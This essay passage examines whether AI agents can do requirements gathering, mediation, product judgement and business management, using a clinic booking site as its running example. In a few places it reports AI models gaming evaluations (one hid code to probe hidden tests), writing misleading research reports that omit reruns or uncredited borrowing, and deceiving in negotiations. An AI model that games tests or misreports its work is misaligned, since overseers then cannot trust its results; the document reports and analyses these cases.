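Many of these scores depend on a model that plays the client. Jin and colleagues compared theirs with people in 33 interviews about a salon and a ski resort, apparently the same interviews Korn and colleagues collected. The model and the people largely agreed on when to reveal a requirement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model withheld information in 13 percent of the cases where a person gave it, and volunteered it in 8 percent of the cases where a person did not. If these are the same interviews, the people were students playing clients, so the check did not compare the model with real clients.

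Comparisons with real users are less encouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who did 165 tasks with AI agents. The simulated users cooperated too readily and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test.

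*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. The researchers recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do retail tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

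In a retail task, the customer already knows what they want. The gap is probably wider for requirements, because a simulated client can reveal only what somebody has written into its instructions. Li and colleagues took their requirements from conversations between clients and freelancers, so the test can't include a need that no freelancer uncovered. A high score is good evidence that an agent can collect what clients are able to tell it, but much weaker evidence that it would have found out about the held-back appointments.

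### Thousands of interviews

The strongest evidence with real people comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision.

Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73 percent of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer and 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human one. The AI group was also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. When applicants could choose, 78 percent picked the AI. But 5 percent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7 percent had technical problems. eWeek's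 *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews. This extra review uses up some of the time saved.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been consistency. It followed the same guide as the recruiters but covered more topics on average. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) suggest that AI helps most when a firm has many workers conduct the same interview, because differences between interviewers add noise to the firm's decisions.

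A firm selling booking sites to 2,000 clinics would have much the same task, except at the first few clinics, where nobody knows yet which questions to put in the interview guide. The hiring agent also had only the applicant's words to work with, whereas an analyst at a clinic's front desk can see the list taped to the desk.

Smaller studies compare the quality of the conversation more directly. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a text interview with a person or an AI system, and analysed 41 interviews. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65 percent more text from the students. The answers were about equally specific, but with so few interviews the study could have missed a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The AI model was tiny by late-2026 standards, and it malfunctioned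 on the first day, so they discarded four of its interviews.

*MimiTalk* (2025) reports that AI interviews brought out candid views on sensitive topics, while human interviewers were better at capturing cultural and emotional nuance. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) recommends AI for short, focused, low-risk interviews. That would include asking forty patients how they would prefer to cancel an appointment, but not finding out why the receptionists dislike the manager's plan.

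AI can already interview far more people than a human analyst can. Anthropic tested a Claude-based interviewer on 1,250 professionals. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a similar system interviewed Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. It reached 80,508 people in seven days, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. A software firm could use such a system to interview every patient at the clinic, which no analyst has time to do. These totals don't show whether a skilled person would have learned more from each conversation.

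### Bargaining and mediating

Requirements work mostly needs an agent that mediates, looking for a deal that all the parties can accept, rather than one that bargains to get a good deal for one party.

Suppose the manager and the doctors disagree about whether 40 or 80 percent of appointments should go online, and about who may block out time in a doctor's diary. The manager values winning on the online share at 8 points and winning on the diary at 2. The doctors value them at 3 and 7. If they compromise halfway on both issues, 60 percent of appointments go online and each side gets 5 points. If the manager gets 80 percent and the doctors get control of the diary, the manager gets 8 points and the doctors get 7.

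The second deal is better for both of them, but it leaves only 20 percent of appointments offline, and the receptionists hold back about a third. A mediator would have to bring the receptionists into the discussion and reconsider the deal, while an agent bargaining for the manager would have no reason to do so.

Many of the experiments test bargaining. The largest, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), ran about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents using prompts from human competitors. *PieArena* (Zhu and Cui, 2026) used cases from business school courses and found that a leading model did as well as or better than trained business students. The models tested differed in how much they deceived the other side.

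Matching business students still leaves plenty of room for improvement. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave AI agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents understood these preferences accurately but didn't reliably use them to get better deals. They often gave the other side what it wanted without gaining on the issues that mattered most to themselves, and the final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. An agent like this might understand that the doctors care most about their diaries and still settle on 60 percent because the manager opened with 100 and the doctors with 20.

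AI negotiators also respond to pressure. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), AI sellers conceded about three times as steeply to angry AI buyers as to happy ones, though the angry buyers almost never closed a deal. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) reviews older experiments in which an agent could raise its payoff by 20 percent by pretending to be desperate. In another study it reviews, AI agents agreed more readily than people, which made negotiations more efficient but the outcomes less equal. The paper's own system calculates every price with fixed rules and uses the language model only for the wording.

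Such weaknesses would do more harm in a mediator. If one doctor threatens to leave and the agent gives in, patients who don't use the web and aren't part of the conversation may lose out. Most of these experiments predate the summer of 2026, so the best current models may give in less easily to pressure, but they haven't been through the same tests.

The evidence on mediation is thinner but more favourable. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) gave people in a dispute an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or none. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the novices did and suggested more trade-offs. It may also have helped people find deals like the 8-and-7 one at the clinic, but that result was only marginally significant. An experienced mediator might have done much better than the novices.

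Research on requirements negotiation often uses AI agents in place of stakeholders. In *QUARE* (2026), each agent argues for a different quality of the software, and the system records why they compromised. *ArgRE* (2026) also has AI agents negotiate requirements with one another. This can reveal conflicts between requirements before anyone builds them, but it doesn't get agreement from real stakeholders, such as the clinic's doctors. The clinic would need a mediator for several groups that have unequal power and must keep working together, and none of these experiments tests whether AI can do that.

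### What better models could change

Even an AI that interviewed people perfectly couldn't commit the clinic to 60 percent. Somebody with authority would still have to accept the number and answer for it, however capable the model. According to earlier research cited in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), requirements must come from the customer or have the customer's approval, even when experts think the AI's version is good.

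But the need for authority doesn't keep AI out of the analyst's work, because the software firm's analyst has no authority over the clinic either. She proposes a rule and the manager approves it. An AI system could propose rules too, much as the hiring agent collected information and left the decision to recruiters. The clinic could even let an agent move the online share between 50 and 70 percent by itself, though that would be the clinic's decision however good the agent is.

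Trust depends partly on how well the AI converses. Applicants in the hiring experiment found the AI noticeably less natural to talk to, and better speech and fewer breakdowns would probably persuade some of those who refused it. Trust also depends on who sees the answers. A receptionist might privately admit to an analyst that she ignores one of the manager's rules, but say nothing to an AI system that sends its transcripts to the manager. A believable promise of confidentiality might make her more willing to talk, but a smarter model wouldn't.

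Some preferences don't exist until people start discussing them. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated customer when to start and stop measuring response time. The real customer had never decided, and the agent correctly recorded the question as open. Liu and colleagues say that customers often can't answer such questions until they see results. Better models can help by noticing open questions earlier and building prototypes for people to react to.

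The interviewer then has some influence over what people come to want. If the doctors first see a site with 60 percent of appointments online, 60 may start to seem normal, but 80 could have seemed normal if they had seen that first. Researchers can't score an agent on finding the right number because no answer key contains it. An agent that learned from clients' approval might also learn to exploit its influence over them. A careful interviewer, human or AI, could at least show the doctors several versions, in a different order for each doctor.

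## Can AI choose what to build and judge whether it worked?

Even after the clinic agrees on 60 percent, the site can still have effects that nobody expected, such as the rise in missed appointments when patients booked spare slots. An agent in charge of the site would have to keep choosing changes, releasing them, measuring their effects and revising them for as long as the site ran. Coding agents already do something similar with a test suite. But tests finish in minutes and usually give the same result every time, whereas feedback from users is slow and easy to misread.

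### Why users are harder to learn from than tests

Suppose the firm wants to know whether limiting each patient to one open booking would reduce missed appointments. It applies the limit to a random half of the patients and compares them with the rest, because a flu outbreak or a bus strike can also change the number of missed appointments. If the limit cuts missed appointments from 9 to 7 percent, the firm needs about 2,900 appointments in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The clinic sees 90 patients a day who booked online, so the test takes about thirteen weeks.

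Even then, the groups affect each other, which distorts the comparison. When half the patients stop booking spare slots, the other half find more slots free. An average can also hide differences between users. The limit might do no harm to most patients but stop a mother from booking for her three children through one account.

The firm also has to decide what to measure. The clinic wants sick people to get care, but missed appointments are easier to count, so the firm uses them as a proxy. An agent told to reduce missed appointments could bar everyone who has missed two. The number would fall, but some of the patients who most need a doctor would no longer see one. A drop in phone calls is just as ambiguous, since patients may be booking online or may have given up.

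Test suites are proxies too, and agents sometimes exploit them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same test setup. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. An engineer who suspects this can read the code the same day, but it may take months before anyone suspects that a measure of user behaviour is misleading.

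### Microsoft's AI Software Factory

One of the most complete attempts to automate the whole loop comes from Microsoft. In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026) observe that even a tenfold gain in coding productivity brings only modest end-to-end gains, much as it made the clinic's project only 1.56 times as fast. They attribute this to two shortages outside coding.

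Missing data and missing feedback both make it harder to automate the stages of software development other than coding. Programmers have left decades of records of how they made decisions, such as design documents and discussions of pull requests, and AI models learned from them. Records of the other stages are often missing or hard to connect with one another, and this kind of shortage delays automation in the model by Farboodi and colleagues. Compilers and tests check code automatically, but nothing comparable checks whether code matches a vague request or whether a feature was worth building.

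Pavlenko and colleagues make the problem manageable by limiting their factory to data systems (databases and other software that stores and retrieves information) and to tasks with an objective that a machine can measure, such as how long a query takes.

An agent called Hotspan chooses what to work on. An engineer gives it a loose goal, such as making a service faster, and it proposes specific measures and constraints, which the engineer can correct. It then uses telemetry (the measurements that running software records about itself), code analysis, and past reviews to search for wasteful code. This evidence comes from a knowledge base called the World Model, which also supplies design documents and records of past incidents.

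Hotspan ranks the candidates by expected return on investment. The return depends on how often the code runs and how much it could improve. For example, saving 2 milliseconds on a function that runs a million times a day saves 2,000 seconds a day, while saving a second on one that runs a thousand times a day saves 1,000. The investment includes the cost of running the models and tests, the risk of breaking something for customers, and the reviewer's effort. If the first function required three times the investment, the second would rank higher. Hotspan also marks down targets with weak evidence. It then packages each chosen target with tests and benchmarks, and the engineer gets another chance to intervene.

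A system called Darwin runs tens or hundreds of coding agents on the target. Each agent tries an idea, tests and debugs it, and records what it learned so the others don't repeat its work.

Pavlenko and colleagues want to test new code before release by running it beside the live system on a copy of users' traffic, which they call flighting. Both versions handle the same requests under the same conditions, so the old code shows what would have happened without the new code. But setting this up is still largely manual because it involves core infrastructure and private data.

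Testing with copied traffic would also not reveal what went wrong at the clinic, because patients would still see only the old site's responses. The firm could learn that the new site finds free slots faster and never crashes, but it would have to let some patients use the site to learn that they will book three slots and forget two.

AutoSRE helps with incidents, such as outages, after software is released. It turns past investigations into a graph that links problems to the actions people took and what they observed next. During a new incident, agents find the matching symptoms in the graph and follow the paths that fixed similar incidents. The system then gives more weight to paths that work and gradually reduces the weight of unused ones. Learning is fairly easy here because everybody can see whether the service has recovered.

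### What the threefold gain measures

Microsoft's performance team produced 0.35 pull requests per engineer-hour with these tools. Pavlenko and colleagues estimate that this is 4.7 times the rate of manual development and three times the rate with the best agentic coding tools. The figure counts only the 43 percent of the team's time spent improving applications, and leaves out the 57 percent spent building the infrastructure and connecting new codebases to it. With those hours included, the rate would be about 2.0 times that of manual development and 1.3 times that with the best agentic tools. Some of that work won't recur, so the long-run gain probably lies between the two sets of figures.

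Pull requests are also a proxy, and engineers still review these. The measured improvements are better evidence. The median change improved its target, such as speed or memory use, by a factor of 1.72, and the top tenth improved theirs by at least a factor of 10. In a separate trial on 45 open-source systems, with a budget of $2,500 each, Darwin improved every system, and the best 20 gained 13.8 percent on average. The team acknowledges that its engineers may instinctively pick problems that suit Darwin, though the open-source trial partly addresses that concern.

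The factory therefore automates some of the choice of what to build, but it avoids most stakeholder work. Database users already agree that queries should be fast and correct, so nobody has to ask them. At the clinic, an agent like Hotspan might discover that the site checks six diaries one after another, and fix it. But it couldn't rank "more slots online" against "doctors control their diaries" by expected return until somebody had decided what each was worth. In Microsoft's process, the engineer has two chances to intervene, when the objective is set and when the agent decides how to measure success.

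### Good engineering, poor judgement

Research is a reasonable comparison for product decisions because researchers also have to choose what to try and decide whether it worked, usually without a test suite to settle the question. However, research mostly doesn't involve the people a product would affect.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing credits. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear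 rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in to patch a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The agents' early ideas were good too, and resembled those the authors had started with. But when experiments went badly, the agents dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect changed data, failed, and argued that no such method could work, which one author called "a huge leap".

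This happened even though AI reviewers had raised many of the objections to the agents' drafts that the human experts later made. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool. An agent at the clinic could fail in the same way by rewording the reminder message fifteen times without ever asking whether patients should be able to book two weeks ahead.

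Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the submissions. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing. Still, the reviewers' complaints about tiny datasets and unsupported conclusions don't seem to come from a preference for their own methods.

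### When the agent reports its own success

The research group Epoch AI ran a test with a clearer target. It asked two models to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 hours of processor time and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

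Both models' write-ups were misleading. The agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance, and transcripts show they recognised this. If such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above average without any real improvement. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also overstated how novel their methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the agents' research carefully, which removes part of the reason for delegating it.

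Newer models had probably seen the human method in training, but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding it, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. So the agents had trouble sticking with a good idea as well as choosing one.

Kirgis and colleagues, in contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted, and a supervising agent caught the false results its assistants reported. Epoch's agents had a single score to raise, which may have made them more likely to pick out lucky runs, but the two studies also used different models and instructions. At a software firm, the agent that chose a feature therefore shouldn't be the only one to report whether it worked.

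Other tests also find weaknesses in judgement. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work towards a measurable training target, the models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, and none found a fundamentally new method. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and the leading models scored 65 percent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including these two newer models, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

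Anthropic's account of its own research is more optimistic. According to The Decoder, the company says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. This is compatible with the other results if the few decisions left to people matter most, since the percentage counts choosing the question and choosing the next setting to try as one decision each.

### Agents that run businesses

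Running a small business requires an agent to choose what to do and judge whether it worked, and the results can be measured in money. The best agents now do this well in simulation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days in *AutoVend*, starting with 40,000 yuan. The agents chose products, set prices, ordered stock and paid for each visit to refill a machine. The researchers built the simulated demand from real sales records and compared the agents with a program that followed fixed rules for stock and prices.

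| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted | Profit lost to poor prices (yuan per machine per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 30.18 |
| Fixed rules | 211 | 0.17% | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 3.29 |

Every agent made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules. The last two columns, wasted stock and pricing losses, can be badly misleading as measures of performance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest figures in both but finished next to last. Its machines were empty on a quarter of all machine-days, and an empty machine has no stock to waste or misprice. A manager who looked only at those two columns would have chosen Claude Sonnet 5.5 over an agent that earned more than four times as much.

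The agents also learned little from experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on, even where an agent had improved its waste or pricing. Changes in season and stock could explain some of the slowdown. Other failures were clearer. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to distribute more units of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that hadn't sold for a month, when the warehouse already held 2,158.

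Real customers have been much harder to win. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models thought up and ran five businesses each. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business started with $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and email, and that people were not allowed to help.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
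|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first on profit without selling anything, mainly because it spent little. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three. Profit over 77 hours is a poor measure of a new business, since most new firms spend money before they earn any. Claude's eleven sales may be a better sign, or Claude may just have paid for them with more advertising. A test of several months, with people running similar businesses under the same rules, would be far more informative.

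In a longer trial, Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm in spring 2026 and put an AI agent called Mona in charge. After two weeks, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described it as a success. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. The early customers may have come out of curiosity, and an agent that judged its menu by the first two weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

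The company's shop in San Francisco has had similar trouble. Its AI manager, Luna, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the staff policy it wrote. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. These cases are weak evidence about AI's judgement in general, because many cafés and shops run by people fail too, and nobody ran a matching business under a human manager for comparison.

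None of these tests asked an agent to design or interpret a randomised experiment on users, which the clinic would need. Current models can probably handle the statistics, but Epoch's reruns suggest a different risk. If an agent tried twenty wordings of a reminder message that all worked as well as the old one, and tested each against it at the 5 percent level, it would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one apparent winner. A firm could guard against this by having someone other than the agent set the measure and the length of the experiment in advance.

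### Where more data helps

A firm with 2,000 clinics could learn much faster than a firm with one. It could turn on the booking limit at 1,000 clinics chosen at random, so that patients with and without the limit don't compete for the same slots. Within weeks it would probably know how the limit affects missed appointments, phone calls and different kinds of patients. An agent with those records could predict the effects at a new clinic better than an analyst who has worked with three clinics. Much of product judgement is this kind of prediction, and AI should get better at it as firms record more of their releases and the results.

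The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study received the right criticisms but used them poorly, so more data wouldn't have helped. Better models may well learn when to abandon an approach, since this is a skill that doesn't require a human.

Experiments alone can't settle a choice between people's goals. Suppose an experiment shows beyond doubt that the limit prevents 60 missed appointments a month but causes 100 extra phone calls, mostly from parents and from patients who need two doctors. The manager cares about the missed appointments, while the receptionists care about the calls. The clinic can measure how long the calls take, and an agent might find a rule that exempts parents and removes most of the conflict. If some conflict remains, the clinic still has to decide how many extra calls it will accept to prevent a missed appointment, and further experiments can't answer that.

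An agent could estimate an answer from the clinic's past decisions. But if the manager usually got her way, the agent would learn to put her goals first, and each additional decision in its data would make it match her priorities more accurately. Patients who gave up on the website and the phone line would barely appear in the records.

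## Are companies giving this work to AI agents or hiring people for it?

Under Premise 4, firms will put AI agents into stakeholder work once coding no longer slows them down, but they could also assign more people to it. Suppose coding agents let the clinic's software firm build three sites in the time one used to take, so it needs three times as many conversations with receptionists. The firm could hire two more analysts, send its programmers to talk to the receptionists, or have an AI agent phone them. As of late 2026, staffing ratios, job listings and records of AI use give some idea of which is happening.

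### One engineer for each product manager

Andrew Ng makes the best-known case that people will do this work. In *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, he argues that software teams using coding agents now get stuck deciding what to build, which takes longer than building it. He says he increasingly values product managers who understand users well and decide quickly. In a second letter, *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, he describes teams cutting the number of engineers per product manager from about eight to as few as one.

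This is an observation from practice, and Ng doesn't say how many teams have done it or how well they performed. If one product manager can keep eight engineers busy, and continues to work at the same pace, each engineer would have to become eight times as productive to need a full-time product manager. By the same reasoning, the customer-support firm that doubled its pull requests per developer would need one product manager for every four engineers.

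Ng doesn't think a one-to-one ratio is best either, because the two people lose time explaining things to each other. The fastest teams he sees have engineers who understand users and make product decisions themselves. If he is right, the ratio is a poor measure of where stakeholder work goes, since a team of five engineers who all talk to customers does plenty of it without a product manager. He has also seen engineers build features faster than marketing could explain them to users, and he says a legal department might need a week to review what took a day to build.

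He makes an exception for products that need a huge number of small decisions, such as which advertisement to show on each page. No product manager could review them all, so automated systems run the experiments. By the same logic, a firm with 2,000 clinics might let software pick the best hour for each patient's reminder, while a person decides whether to let patients book two weeks ahead.

The consultants interviewed in McKinsey's *AI-powered software development* also say that their clients' bottleneck moved first to code review and then to product management. They describe a trial in which one product manager and three developers finished a redesign in four days, while a group four times as large, working in the usual way, took four weeks. That is about 16 person-days against 320, but the small team had dropped the company's normal process, so AI may account for only part of the difference.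 McKinsey sells advice on this kind of reorganisation.

### Why Anthropic has seventeen

Anthropic has seventeen engineers for each product manager, and the number is rising, which counts against the idea that firms using AI heavily need more product managers. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, was surprised by this, having assumed that product managers would be endlessly busy with new ideas. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the agents its employees directed were working six hours for every hour a person worked. Engineers' code commits had risen fivefold in six months, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

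The rising ratio is evidence against Ng's pattern, but not necessarily against the bottleneck argument. If AI took over part of a product manager's job, or engineers did, as Ng recommends, each manager could serve more engineers and the ratio would rise. And some of Anthropic's engineers train models or run servers, which probably takes little product management, while those who build coding tools can draw on their own needs as programmers.

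Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck, but much of that attention goes to the agents. The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. Hochstein points out that reading alone would take 424 hours for everything an engineer's agents write in a week, more than twice the hours in a week.

The study's most quoted figure is that agents spend 80 percent of the elapsed time in a session waiting for a person. This figure depends on the agents' speed as well as how quickly people reply, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean a severe shortage of people. An agent that works for 12 minutes and waits for 48 is idle 80 percent of the time. If a new model does the same work in 6 minutes and the person takes just as long to reply, the figure rises to 89 percent, although people are no busier than before. An idle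 agent also costs much less than an idle engineer.

The meeting data address the question more directly. The median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a 16 percent rise even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. This suggests that people still do the work of reaching agreement while handing coding to AI. But the company also tripled in size, which increases meetings with or without AI, and more meetings between engineers wouldn't mean more time with customers.

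Hiring has changed more clearly. Anthropic's hiring managers now value judgment and the ability to work alone more than technical expertise, and junior staff fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study. Other firms seem to be doing something similar. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles.

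### What employers advertise for

Job listings cover many more firms. *State of the product job market in early 2026* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology firms and start-ups.

| Job | Openings worldwide, March 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | over 67,000 | Rising faster since January |
| Product manager | over 7,300 | 75 percent above the low of early 2023 |
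| Designer | about 5,700 | Roughly flat since early 2023 |

Firms clearly want more product managers than they did three years ago. But they are advertising for about nine engineers for each product manager, which doesn't suggest a general move towards one to one. A firm with 80 engineers and 10 product managers that wanted to reach four to one without dismissing anyone would have to hire 10 more product managers and no engineers. If it hired at the market's nine to one, its ratio would rise slightly above the current eight to one.

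Some job openings only replace people who leave, and openings don't show whether existing engineers have started spending more time with users. TrueUp's data also leave out consultancies and firms outside the technology industry, where many business analysts work, and their job is the closest to the one at the clinic's front desk. The flat demand for designers counts slightly against the bottleneck argument, because designers often do the research with users. Rachitsky guesses that engineers now move so fast that they have less chance, and less desire, to involve designers.

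Employers are also still advertising for programmers. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, finds that American listings for software developers have risen by almost 15 percent since Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, while listings in general fell by 7 percent. Developer listings are still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. Senior jobs account for 71 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. Employers may want senior people for their skill with clients, but they may equally want them to design systems and check what the agents produce.

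### Engineers at the customer's office

Companies are advertising many more openings for one kind of stakeholder job, the forward-deployed engineer, who works alongside a customer, learns how the customer's business runs, and builds or adapts software to fit. Listings for this job from January to August 2026 were up more than 1,000 percent from the same months of 2025, while technology listings overall were up 13 percent, according to Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*. The median advertised salary is over $188,000, about 30 percent more than for an ordinary software engineer.

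The software company Palantir created the role in the mid-2000s for intelligence and defence agencies. According to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, those agencies couldn't say exactly what they needed and kept changing their requirements. Ordinary consultants couldn't write the software and ordinary engineers couldn't work inside a classified site, so Palantir sent people who could do both. Like the engineers Ng describes, they worked out the requirements and also wrote code.

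Most of the new jobs involve installing AI, so they don't show that automated coding has pushed people into stakeholder work. Customers buy access to a capable model and then struggle to connect it to their own data and routines, so they need somebody to do it. That demand would exist even if AI could not write code. The timing also fits poorly with automated coding as the cause, because IT Brew's *Will 2026 be the year of the forward-deployed engineer?* (2025) reports that listings had already quintupled in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. The numbers are also still small. LinkUp counted a little over 5,000 listings in early 2026, compared with 7 to 8 million American listings of all kinds.

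The list of employers is better evidence than the growth rate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all advertise these jobs, and Anthropic pays up to $400,000 for some of them. These companies have the best models and a strong incentive to show that an agent can learn a customer's business without help. If agents could already do the whole job, these companies would probably be the first to stop hiring people for it. They may still use agents for much of the work behind each visit, and they have good reason to try because the engineers are expensive.

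### What AI companies offer for the rest of the office

"Giving the work to AI" can mean several things. At the clinic, an agent might draft questions for the analyst to ask the receptionists. It might act after approval, writing to the receptionists once the manager has read the message and pressed a button. Or it might act alone, writing to them, interpreting their replies and changing the booking rules without asking anybody. Premise 4 holds only if acting after approval or acting alone becomes common, and the fear behind the argument is mostly about agents acting alone.

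Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 to bring the abilities of its coding agent to office work, and extended it to phones and the web in July. A user can schedule Cowork to start at six on a Monday morning and have a client meeting briefing and follow-up emails ready when they arrive, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The agent prepares these unattended, but the user still attends the meeting. The State of AI reports that people who aren't developers also use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

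Product planning has similar tools. McKinsey's consultants describe chains of agents that collect user feedback, group it into common complaints, look up competitors, suggest ideas and mock up a prototype, all without supervision. A person then chooses among the options. The agents are still drafting, but their drafts have a great deal of influence. If an agent shows the clinic's manager four ideas taken from patients' online comments, she won't consider the patients who never go online.

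Agents already conduct some conversations alone, such as the job interviews in the Philippines and Anthropic's interviews with its users, though people decided beforehand what the questions were for and afterward what to do with the answers. Agents at Anthropic also schedule meetings, a small way of acting on other people. So far, firms seem more willing to let agents ask questions alone than to let them make decisions.

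### How people use these tools

The most detailed usage records come from Anthropic and cover only its own customers. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sorted 1.2 million May 2026 sessions from more than 600,000 organisations into 20 kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Share of Cowork sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
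| Software development, and running the systems behind it | 15.7% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |
| Meetings and conversations | 1.8% |
| Customer support | 0.8% |

More than four-fifths of the sessions fall outside software, but very few are obviously stakeholder work. The largest category is jobs like combining scattered updates into one report, reconciling spreadsheets and writing checklists for new employees. Meetings and customer support together make up 2.6 percent. The true share of stakeholder work may be higher, because the list has no category for product management, and a session spent summarising patients' complaints could count as research or operations. The low share for software is weak evidence of how much coding is given to AI agents, since developers have Claude Code for that work.

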